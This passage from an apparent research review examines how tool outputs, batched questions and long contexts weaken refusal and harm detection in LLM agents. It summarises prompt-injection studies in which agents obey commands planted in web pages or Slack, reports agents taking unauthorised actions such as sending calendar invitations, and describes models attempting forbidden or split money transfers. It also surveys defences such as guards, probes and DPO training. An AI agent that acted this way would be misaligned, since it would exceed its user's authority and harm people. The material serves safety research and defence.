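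| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Open questions | 1, 3 or 12 |
| Prompt length | 2,000 or 8,000 tokens |
| Harmful share | 2.5% or 5% |
| Format | Prose reply, JSON reply, or prose reply with tool schemas present |

This gives 36 combinations. With 100 harmful requests, each paired with a minimally different harmless one, the experiment needs 7,200 prompts per model, which is manageable for a model with 8 billion parameters.

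The filler should resemble the tasks as closely as possible. A prompt with one open question could include the maths problems from the 12-question version with their answers filled in, so that the two prompts would differ mainly in how many problems still need an answer. The harmful request should appear equally often at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. The main experiment should leave out any instruction against refusing. A smaller one could add such an instruction to the prompts with one and 12 questions, which would fill the empty cell in Kim's comparison.

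For each prompt, the researchers would record the harm projection at three points: the end of the request, the end of the prompt, and just before the model starts its answer to the request. They would record the refusal projection at the last two points. They could supply identical answers to the earlier questions in every run to make the readings at the third point comparable. They would also record the model's accuracy on the maths and whether it refused everything, refused only the harmful request, or answered it.

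A regression could then separate the factors:

log-odds of refusal = b₀ + b₁ log k + b₂ log L + b₃ s + format + interactions

Here k is the number of open questions, L is the length and s is the harmful share. Log-odds rescale a probability so that effects can be added without pushing it below 0 or above 100%. If the number of questions is the cause, b₁ should be clearly negative, and b₂ and b₃ should be near zero. If dilution is the cause, b₃ should be large and positive. The interactions would show whether, for instance, a JSON reply does more damage with 12 questions than with one.

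Adding the harm projection to the equation would connect behaviour to the activations. If refusal falls as k rises, and b₁ shrinks towards zero with the projection included, the extra questions probably reduce refusal by weakening the harm signal. If b₁ hardly changes, the model is refusing less often at the same level of measured harm. The regression can only show correlation, so the researchers would still need to patch the single-prompt signal into the combinations with the most failures and see whether the model refuses again.

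## How tool outputs and documents enter an agent's safety judgment

In most of the experiments described so far, the model received the whole prompt before it started to reply, but an agent's prompt grows while the agent works. Every email, web page or calendar entry the agent reads is added to the same sequence of tokens as the user's request, and most of that text comes from people other than the user.

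### An agent with email, web and calendar tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails, look up the time of a talk on a conference website, and add the talk to a calendar. The table shows what the context contains when the agent updates the calendar. The lengths are invented, and the agent's own short tool calls are left out. Role tags are the template markers that label text as from the developer (system), the user, the model or a tool.

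| Step | Text added to the context | Author | Role tag | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Instructions and tool schemas | Developer | System | 2,000 |
| Request | The three tasks | User | User | 50 |
| Read emails | Messages, one of which asks to move a lunch | Senders | Tool | 1,500 |
| Read web page | The schedule, and a line telling visitors to register | Conference organisers | Tool | 6,000 |
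| Read calendar | Existing entries | User, and people who sent invitations | Tool | 450 |

The user's request is now 0.5% of the context, and two other passages also contain requests, one to move a lunch and one to register for a conference. Both are harmless, so a check for harm would let the agent do either, even though the user asked for neither. The agent should mention the lunch in its summary and not change the calendar entry. If the user had asked it to keep the calendar in line with the emails, moving the lunch would be correct, so a passage's role tag alone doesn't determine what the agent may do.

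An agent can also make the opposite error of complying with a harmful request because it comes from an authorized source. A user who asks for a phishing email is authorized to instruct the agent, and the request carries the correct tag, but the agent should still refuse. An agent therefore has to judge both whether an action is harmful and whether someone with authority asked for it.

Agents can misjudge what they are authorised to do even when nobody is attacking them. In a scheduling task from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), ten models each made four attempts, and in 19 of the 40 runs the model took at least one action the user had not authorised. In 63% of those 19 runs, it sent a calendar invitation. In one run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, each unauthorised action followed from a field in the result of an earlier, permitted tool call. The researchers had added tools that encouraged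 such actions, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

### Role probes

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used a probe to measure how a model's activations represent the role of a piece of text. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for this probe because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user, so the probe could learn to detect either the tags or the style.

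They avoided this by taking passages of ordinary web text and wrapping each one in five different role tags: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. They then trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the activation at each token. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the activations. For each token t, it gives a score such as:

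user score(t) = P(user | activation at t)

The researchers applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they moved the users' messages into tool tags, the user score stayed between 76 and 88%, and the tool score never exceeded 20%. If the tags determined the role, the user score should have dropped to about zero. Style mattered in the same way for the model's own reasoning. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags.

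Ye and colleagues conclude that these models represent "tagged as a user" and "sounds like a user" as the same thing, and that style overrides the tag when the two conflict. The first claim is well supported, because a probe trained only on tags responded strongly to style. The second depends on the probe, because a model could also encode the tags along another direction, which a probe trained on plain web text might not find.

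Results from a working agent suggest that the score affects behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command its user had not given. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The agent obeyed in 2% of the trials with the lowest user scores and 70% of those with the highest. The surrounding text may have raised the score and the obedience separately, so this strong correlation does not prove that the score caused the obedience.

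Position also affects the perceived role. The further a token was from the start of the prompt, the lower its system score, and inserting system tags did not raise the score. A developer's safety rule near the end of a long setup might therefore carry less authority than one at the beginning. For the email agent, the message about lunch is the more immediate risk, because a colleague's polite request sounds much like a user's and the tool tag may do little to distinguish them.

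### From a readable role to a choice of tool

Even if a model represents who is giving an instruction, that information may not affect what the model does next. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers where the information does affect the model's behavior.

A command's role in this experiment was what the user wanted done with it. For example, the user might ask the model to do a sum, or to summarize a note that contains the same sum. Only some of the prompts put the sum in quotation marks. The strictest test reversed the training data's link between quotation marks and role. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B, while a classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and position reached 0.508.

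This seems to conflict with the finding that models confuse roles, but the two tests differ. Here the user's message made the status of the sum explicit, whereas Ye's team used text whose style conflicted with its role tags. The probe may also have detected only whether the user wanted a calculation or a summary, which is relevant to authority but doesn't show that the model tracks who wrote what.

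To find where role affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues used causal tracing, which patches activations from one run into another, layer by layer. They paired 100 requests that needed a weather tool with 100 that needed a calculator. At the last token before the reply, they copied either the whole activation, only its component along the role direction u, or everything except that component. Copying the role component alone gives:

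x′ = x + [(x_other − x) · u]u

The table shows how often each change made Qwen2.5 7B switch tools.

| Layer | Whole activation | Role component only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Role was readable in earlier layers than those where changing this component affected tool choice. A probe with a high AUROC therefore doesn't show where in the model an intervention would work.

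The result is odd, though, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user, so their roles were identical. If the direction measured only role, the two activations should hardly have differed along it, and copying the component should have had no effect. In the late layers, the direction must also carry information about which action comes next. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to this direction and does not isolate role. The result is therefore weaker evidence that role controls the choice of tool than the table suggests.

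Their tests on agents gave similar results. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete office tasks while some tool outputs contain commands from outsiders. The role direction from the simple prompts distinguished runs where the agent obeyed such a command from runs where it resisted, with an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 24. But in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, Qwen obeyed 34.6% of the time without any intervention, and reducing the activations' projection onto the role direction hardly changed that rate. Using a direction computed from other Slack runs, by comparing obedience with resistance, lowered it to 21.2%.

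Directions also worked poorly outside the setting they came from. A direction computed from simple tool outputs lowered obedience to commands in those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on commands in Slack tasks or in the agent's stored memory. It had little effect there even though role remained readable after the researchers removed the information that identified the source. A correction learned from emails might therefore fail on web pages.

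When the team changed the activation at a single position in layer 24, agents obeyed outsiders' commands in 25% of one-step runs but 84% of runs with three or more steps. Changing the activations across the whole tool output worked much better. This may be because the command stays in the context, where later layers and steps can attend to it again.

### The tendency to call a tool

Before choosing a tool, an agent has to decide whether to use one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision mainly in Qwen3 8B. The model starts every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its response shows whether it decided to call a tool.

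The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed by one verb and kept 500 pairs in which the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They used 300 of these pairs to compute the average difference in activations at layer 24 just before the response, which they call the tool-call vector. On the other 200 pairs, adding the vector made the model call a tool for every "discuss" request, and subtracting it prevented every tool call for the "write" requests.

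The vector also worked, without being recomputed, in long agent runs from a telecom customer-service benchmark. These runs had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 37% of the tool calls the agent would have made. Adding it caused tool calls on 70% of the turns where the agent would have answered in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

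Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the setup to see why the model tended to call tools. The table gives the average probability that the model starts a call.

| Setup in the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schemas and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Without the tool schemas | 95% | 41% |
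| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The tendency to make a call comes mostly from the format template, which shows the model how to write one. The schemas make this tendency depend more on what the user asks for. Part of their effect comes from their length, since other text of the same length had an intermediate effect. These results complicate the suggestion in *Tool Specifications Matter* that schemas themselves become a cue to act. That study measured the harm signal, which schemas may still weaken.

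Requests to discuss something activate features in layers 21 to 23 that oppose the vector, while requests to do something do little to change the tendency to call a tool. When the researchers disabled the five most influential opposing features, the model called a tool on 25.5% of "discuss" requests, up from none. In all seven models they tested, calling a tool was the default for a task, and something in the request had to suppress it.

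None of the requests were harmful, so the experiments don't show whether recognising harm suppresses tool calls by the same route. There is some reason to doubt it, because a harmful instruction, such as one to send a phishing email, can need a tool. The features that oppose unnecessary calls would then probably stay inactive, and refusal would have to stop the call in another way.

A behavioural experiment shows how much the opportunity to act can matter. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and rules with and without a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank. The rules banned any transfer above $1,000 and any attempt to split a larger sum into smaller transfers. The table shows how often the models broke or tried to break these rules when they had the tool.

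| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as calling the transfer an internal correction | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Stresses an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did for 18% of the arithmetic requests, 18% of the emergencies and 2% of the claims of authority, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text. Mistral broke the rules for emergencies equally often with and without the tool.

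Only the tool differed between the two conditions, which supports a causal effect. The result also fits the lower refusal rates that other researchers found when tools were visible. But one rate measures bad advice and the other measures forbidden transfers, so the two are not directly comparable. The study also reports that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of arithmetic cases when the software blocked them, but completed them in 41% when it did not. The researchers attribute the gap to the blocking. That explanation can't be right as stated, because the lower figure comes from runs in which nothing was blocked.

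### Detecting drift from the user's task

An earlier line of work tried to detect the moment when a document changes what a model is about to do. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, called this task drift. They recorded the activation at the last token after the model had read only the user's request, and again after it had also read a document:

change = x(request and document) − x(request)

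They trained a linear classifier on this change to distinguish clean documents from ones with an added instruction. For the email agent, this would mean comparing the activations before and after it reads the conference page. The classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in each of six models. Its training examples contained only ordinary added instructions, but it also detected harmful ones.

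The method was trained on prompts with one user task, but it could still distinguish clean documents from altered ones when the user set two. It could also distinguish an instruction from a question that was a natural part of the text. In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC for this distinction was only 0.577 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23, so the difference became readable later in the model. On a harder set that included code, tool use and documents of more than 10,000 tokens, the AUROC fell to 0.934 in Phi-3 14B. Retraining on similar material raised it to 0.989.

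The activations changed by about the same amount whether or not the model followed the added instruction. The detector therefore shows that the model has registered an instruction but does not predict whether the model will follow it. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this an advantage for security, since any instruction in a document is suspect. The detector would be less useful for the email agent, whose inbox is full of legitimate requests between people.

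Researchers have since used role probes and causal tracing to try to measure more than the presence of a new instruction. In their review of related research, Yu, Xing and colleagues also describe a method by Dong and colleagues that uses a model's activations to detect exposure to an outsider's command, then triggers protective reasoning.

Other recent work measures drift through behaviour. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests whether discarded instructions still affect the result when a user revises a task over several turns. Models scored 0.778 when they received the final task in one turn and 0.469 when the user reached it through revisions. They scored 0.734 in a conversation of matched length without revisions, so extra turns and text account for only about a seventh of the loss. *DriftGuard* (2026) examines whether an item in an agent's memory changes which tool the agent selects,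 the arguments it supplies or the order of its calls, and then whether that change affects security or the task. Both methods could catch errors that a single comparison before and after a document would miss.

### Harmless text that reads like an instruction

A document can distract a model even when nobody intends it to. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of texts that were themselves tasks. For example, a model might have to translate a maths problem without solving it. Their benchmark, DIM-Bench, contains 2,000 such items.

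On average, the models followed the user's instruction on 74% of the maths problems and 61% of the coding requests, but only 5% of the time when the text was a passage followed by a question about it. In most of those failures, they tried to answer the question. Longer passages made this worse. When the task was translation, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 31% for passages of about 360 tokens to 2% for those of about 3,000. Hwang and colleagues suggest this may be because longer passages put the question further from the user's instruction. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

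Office documents contain stray notes more often than complete tasks. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from texts such as emails, drafts and work orders, each with three leftover remarks about things like format or tone. To pass, a model had to complete the user's task, ignore all three remarks and keep the right format.

In the Qwen3 family, with written reasoning turned off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 38% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate further in dense models of up to 32 billion parameters, but raised it in the three mixture-of-experts models. The larger models may be better at recognizing a request in a stray remark, and so more likely to carry it out. In DIM-Bench, however, Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B version in almost every category.

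Su and colleagues looked for an explanation in perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. They compared replies that followed the stray remarks with correct ones:

margin = perplexity(distracted reply) / perplexity(correct reply)

The margin shrank from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32B model, so the distracted replies were less implausible to larger models. But all the distracted replies came from Qwen3 235B, and its writing may be less surprising to larger models in the same family because they write more like it. The shrinking margin is therefore only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

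Neither benchmark involves harmful content or a running agent, so applying their results to the email agent is an inference. It is a modest one, since an agent that makes the same mistake could register the user for the conference because the page told visitors to register.

### Harmful aims spread over several passages

In the previous examples, each request for an action appears in one place. A harmful aim can also be spread across several passages, none of which states it, so that a model can infer it only by combining them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on this problem.

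The researchers presented each of 100 harmful requests in four ways. In the control condition, a document contained the complete request. In the others, two, three or four passages each held part of the information, and connecting more passages took more steps. The user's final question was always the same neutral request to describe the procedure that the passages implied. The researchers placed the passages in up to 64,000 tokens of text from books. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

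| Presentation of the harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two passages to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three passages in a chain | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four passages with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the loss in safety appears before any filler text is added, so having to infer the harmful aim matters more than length. Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75–82% of the scattered requests, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 2–14%. "Safe" here means any response that doesn't fully carry out the harmful aim, including a confused answer.

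The models could usually combine the passages to work out the aim. When Fu and colleagues split harmless aims in the same way, gpt-oss-20b correctly reconstructed every aim split across four passages at 64,000 tokens. It responded safely to only 40% of the harmful equivalents. This doesn't prove that it reconstructed each harmful aim, but difficulty with reconstruction is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

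The models' written reasoning gives some indication of whether they missed the harm or noticed it and continued. With gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and 16,000 tokens of context, 73% of responses were unsafe because the model did not identify the aim as harmful. In another 20%, it gave a warning and complied anyway. High effort reduced these figures to 13% and 10%. More reasoning helped most in long contexts: at 64,000 tokens, safe responses by gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. This is some of the better evidence for the view that safety checks compete for limited capacity, because recognising the harm here takes several steps of reasoning.

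These were single prompts to chat models, and nobody examined the models' activations, so any account of the harm signal is an inference. But the harm of the combined aim can't appear in the activations until the model has processed the last necessary passage. Before then, there may be no strong signal to dilute. A detector that relies on the single most harmful token, like the best untuned design in the Gemini experiments, could fail to flag any of the passages.

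An agent might encounter the pieces of a harmful request in an email, a web page and a calendar entry. A check that examines each tool output separately could approve all three. A probe could detect the combined aim only after the model has processed the last piece, and the model might not represent that aim clearly until it begins to reason or write.

### Which results come from running agents

| Source | Measured while an agent used tools | Measured in single prompts or chats |
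|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | User scores predict obedience to outsiders' commands | Style outweighs role tags |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Changing activations alters obedience | Role is readable before it affects tool choice |
| Gong and colleagues | The tool-call vector starts and stops calls | The format template creates the tendency to call |
| Yu, Carroll and Bentley | Rule-breaking with a transfer tool | Advice without the tool |
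| *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* | Actions beyond the user's request | None |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | None | Activations change when a document adds an instruction |
| Hwang and colleagues, Su and colleagues | None | Harmless text distracts models from the user's task |
| Fu and colleagues | None | Models often miss harm that they have to infer |

Some agent studies examined the model's activations, but they measured role or the tendency to call a tool, and none tracked a harm direction as tool outputs accumulated. Rodríguez and colleagues measured harm scores in agent prompts, but only before the first tool call. It is therefore unknown whether the harm signal for a user's request would still be readable after the agent had processed the emails, the web page and the calendar.

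## What restores refusal and harm detection in crowded prompts

Several teams have tried to repair refusal and harm detection in crowded prompts. Most of their remedies are based on a theory of what goes wrong, so trying the remedy also tests the theory. For example, if tool schemas weaken refusal, a model that judges the request without seeing them should refuse more often. A successful remedy is only modest evidence for the theory, though, because it can work without acting on the original cause.

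### Judging the request before the agent runs

SafeKeep, the safeguard from *Tool Specifications Matter*, separates judging a request from carrying it out. First, the agent's own model receives the agent's instructions, the user's request and plain-text descriptions of the tools, and answers YES if carrying out the request would be unsafe or NO if it would be safe. If the answer is NO, the agent runs with its usual tool schemas. If the answer is YES, the software blocks the tools and begins the reply with a short refusal, which the model continues.

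The researchers tested SafeKeep on 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm and 176 harmless ones that involve similar tools. Across four models, average refusal of harmful requests rose from 23.8% without a safeguard to 70.6% with SafeKeep. Some of that gain could come from asking about safety at all, so they also tested SafeJudge, a version that keeps the schemas in the first step, and it refused 45.0%. Both versions ask the same question and can block the same tools, so the 26-point difference between them comes from the format of the tool descriptions. The other 21 points of the gain come from adding a separate judgement.

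The study reports refusals and overall accuracy. Since half of the requests are harmless, these figures also give the share of harmless requests that each version handled correctly:

harmless handled correctly = 2 × accuracy − harmful refused

| Model | Harmful refused: no judge | Judge with schemas | Judge with plain text | Harmless handled correctly: no judge | Judge with schemas | Judge with plain text |
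|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 94% | 57% | 87% |

The format accounted for nearly all of the difference in Llama, where a judge that saw schemas approved almost everything. In GPT-5.4 mini, the judge that saw schemas refused more harmful requests than the one that saw plain text, but it also mishandled 43% of the harmless ones. Schemas therefore seem to make both models' judgements less accurate, but they made Llama too permissive and GPT-5.4 mini too strict. These results fit better with the finding that schemas bring harmful and harmless scores closer together than with the idea that schemas simply reduce refusal.

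SafeKeep needs an extra model call for each request, and the study gives no figures for the added time or tokens. SafeKeep also mishandled about 11% of harmless requests on average, compared with 2% for the unprotected agents. Adding a prompt that lists common kinds of harmful request and tells the agent to refuse them takes less compute, and it raised average refusal to 42%.

SafeKeep's success doesn't show that the agent's own refusal signal has recovered, because the assessor reads a different prompt and the opening words of the refusal commit the model to declining. The schema direction may still weaken refusal in the agent, but SafeKeep stops the agent from acting on the requests it catches.

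### Raising the share of harmful text

If harmless text dilutes the harm signal, detection should recover when harmful words make up more of the input. Chen and colleagues tried, in six guard models, two ways of increasing that share, neither of which requires retraining.

Chunked detection cuts the input into consecutive pieces of 64 to 512 words, and the guard classifies each piece separately. If it labels any piece unsafe, the whole input counts as unsafe. A 50-word request makes up about 0.2% of a 32,000-word document but about 10% of a 512-word piece.

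Attention sharpening keeps the text whole and changes the few attention heads that focus on harmful content. It divides their scores by a temperature τ between 0 and 1 before the softmax:

aᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ / τ)

In the earlier toy head, each harmful token had 20 times the weight of a harmless one. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio, making it 400. The share of attention on 50 harmful tokens among 32,000 harmless ones then rises from 3% to 38%.

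The best settings varied with input length, so Chen and colleagues added a routing table that selects each guard's settings based on the input's length and whether it is a user's prompt or a model's response. The guard first judges the whole input as usual, and the remedy applies only if it judges the input "safe". The results below are averages for the six guards. F1 combines recall with precision, and the token counts are relative to one ordinary check.

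| | Ordinary guard | Chunked detection | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for unsafe texts | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False alarms | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 256 words | 1 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| Tokens processed at about 32,000 words | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

Across five test sets, chunking improved the main score by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. Sharpening is the better test of dilution because it acts directly on attention. Chunking also helped when harmful text was plentiful. In one attack, dozens of harmful demonstrations precede the harmful request, and chunking raised detection from 74% to 100%. For one guard, YuFeng-XGuard, detection rose from 11% to 100%, but mainly because the guard had given unreadable answers to 88% of the prompts when they were not chunked. That test set contained no harmless inputs, so a guard that flagged everything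 would have scored 100%.

Chunking raises more false alarms because it gives the guard more chances to make one. If each of N harmless pieces independently had a probability p of setting off the alarm, the whole input would do so with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 1%, 64 pieces give a false-alarm rate of 47%. For the longest inputs, the measured rate was 35% with 64 pieces of 512 words and 75% with 512 pieces of 64 words. Attention sharpening avoids this problem but requires access to the guard's internal computations, which commercial services rarely provide.

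Chunking can also miss harm that no single piece contains. For example, the recipients of the supposed security-drill message may appear thousands of words after the request. The guard may reasonably approve both pieces, and combining two "safe" verdicts cannot reveal the connection between the passages. Overlapping pieces would help only if the two passages were close together. Chen and colleagues inserted each harmful text whole, so their tests don't measure this failure, which matters for the scattered aims that Fu and colleagues studied. The initial check of the whole input could still catch such an aim, but long inputs weaken that check.

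Repeating the harmful request is another way to raise its share of the prompt. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* reports that this lowered failures to refuse by 7.6% on average in agents that examine images. But repetition also changes the request's position, so the result does not isolate the effect of dilution.

In another test from the same study, the researchers replaced a zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. This also put the harmful image back into the context, but the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool. Repeating the image alone apparently isn't enough, so the gain may depend on repeating the words or on placing them immediately before the answer.

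### Training on batches of questions

Kim and colleagues tested whether training could stop models from answering a harmful question in a batch. Their reward-model results had suggested that safety training gives too weak a preference for safe replies to batches. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on 500 batches of five questions, each with one harmful question at a random position.

The experiment compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate an ideal reply, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it sees a safe and an unsafe reply and learns to make the safe one relatively more likely. The table gives the share of harmful questions the model answered in batches of 12, averaged over different positions.

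| Training | Llama, JailbreakBench | Llama, StrongREJECT | Phi-4, JailbreakBench | Phi-4, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.3% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 34.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.8% | 29.8% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

DPO worked even though the training batches contained general instructions and the test batches were larger and contained maths problems. It took only one or two passes through the training examples and changed a small set of added weights. Afterwards, accuracy on batches of maths problems was 2.3 points higher in Llama and 1.8 points lower in Phi-4. Those batches were entirely harmless, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the models still answer the other 11 questions when one is harmful, and a model that refused every mixed batch outright would do just as well in the table.

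Kim and colleagues take DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning as evidence that a weakened preference caused the failures, since both methods made the models familiar with batches. But DPO also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which are useful whatever caused the failures. A better control would be to apply DPO to single questions and then test the model on batches.

The activations are another reason for caution. On a scale where single harmless prompts score 0 and single harmful prompts score 1, the average refusal score for batches rose from 0.147 to 0.404 after DPO. Refusal returned almost completely, even though this score was still less than halfway to that of single harmful prompts. The partial rise may have been enough to trigger refusal, or training may have lowered the threshold. The decision to refuse may also form later, when the model reaches the harmful question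 in its reply.

The existing filters that Kim and colleagues tested did not solve the problem. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 69% of the harmful questions when they were sent alone and 43% when they were in batches of nine, while the rate for Microsoft's Azure service fell from 37% to 19%. Filters that look for unusual wording would also work poorly, because the batches had lower perplexity than the harmful questions alone. A developer who knows where each question begins could send the questions to a guard separately. Detection should then return to its single-question rate, but this requires one check per question and creates more chances for a false alarm.

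### Probes for long and mixed inputs

A probe can trigger an alarm if harm is still readable in the activations, though it cannot make a model refuse. Kramár and colleagues needed a probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash that could find cyberattack requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens without averaging away the signal or raising too many false alarms.

The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average of the token scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

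prompt score = highest value of [Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ] over all ten-token windows

Here sⱼ is a token's score and aⱼ is its learned weight. Thousands of harmless tokens outside a harmful window cannot lower that window's score, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would in a simple maximum. Although it was trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A probe also trained on long prompts missed slightly fewer attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

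Unlike chunked detection, this method divides the text only after the model has processed it, so the activations in a late window can include information from much earlier passages. In principle, the probe could detect an aim spread across several passages, but these tests did not check this because each long attack contained a complete request.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to the language model to classify. One cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

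This research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but it covers only inputs and only cyberattacks. Disguised requests remain hard to detect. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them. The results don't show whether Gemini itself uses the recovered signal to refuse.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended an instruction to the user's message, asking the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the last token of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the reply. The instruction is only 29 tokens long, and the model doesn't have to process the user's message again.

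They tested three models on nine datasets of malicious prompts, each time leaving the test dataset out of the probe's training. As a control, they asked the models for an "A" or "B" classification without saying what the letters meant.

| Model | AUROC change, "malicious or benign" | AUROC change, "A or B" | Caught at 1% false alarms: no instruction | "A or B" | "Malicious or benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
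| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.038 | +0.036 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.032 | +0.027 | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.006 | +0.012 | 30% | 34% | 35% |

AUROC improved about as much with meaningless labels as with meaningful ones, so the request to classify improved the ranking of prompts more than any mention of malice did. At a 1% false-alarm rate, though, meaningful labels helped catch clearly more malicious prompts in Llama and Gemma than meaningless ones did.

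In Gemma, the instruction also made harm directions from different datasets more alike. Without it, they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. A request to classify raised the average to 0.90. If tools or extra tasks rotate the harm direction, such an instruction might rotate it back towards one that an existing probe can detect. This is a guess, because David and Fomin tested only chat-style prompts and left tool transcripts to future work.

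### Tests for agent builders

An agent builder can run useful tests without knowing which explanation is correct. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* recommends testing safety in settings that resemble real use. For an agent, this means testing with the same system prompt, tool schemas, reply format and reasoning settings that its users will have. Each harmful request should be paired with a closely matched harmless one, because a safeguard that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone.

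The builder should score written replies and tool calls separately. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a harmful request, the address of a related web page and a tool to fetch it. When the models called the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. A test that checked only the text would count those cases as safe. This tool only fetched pages, but a model that did the same with a tool that sends money could do harm before anyone read the refusal.

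Counting only tool calls can be just as misleading. Mistral 7B called the tool for 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly using information from its training. Adding safety warnings to the system prompt, the tool description or both lowered harmful calls by an average of 14.2 percentage points. With both warnings, the models still called the tool for 6 to 72% of harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues also trained models to refuse in plain text, which reduced harmful calls in three cases where the model continued to use tools for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, so training a model to refuse in text only partly carries over to its tool calls.

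Next, a builder could vary the tasks around each harmful request. They could compare the phishing request alone with the same request among three or 12 others, changing its position, the subject of the other tasks and the required reply format. Testing only one arrangement is risky because position alone made a large difference in Kim's batches. The builder should also check that the agent still completes the harmless tasks.

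Small tests can miss rare failures. If an agent refuses all n harmful requests in a test, and the requests are a fair random sample, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly:

3 / n

A system that handles all 100 test requests correctly could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. Someone building an agent that can transfer money might want thousands of test cases.

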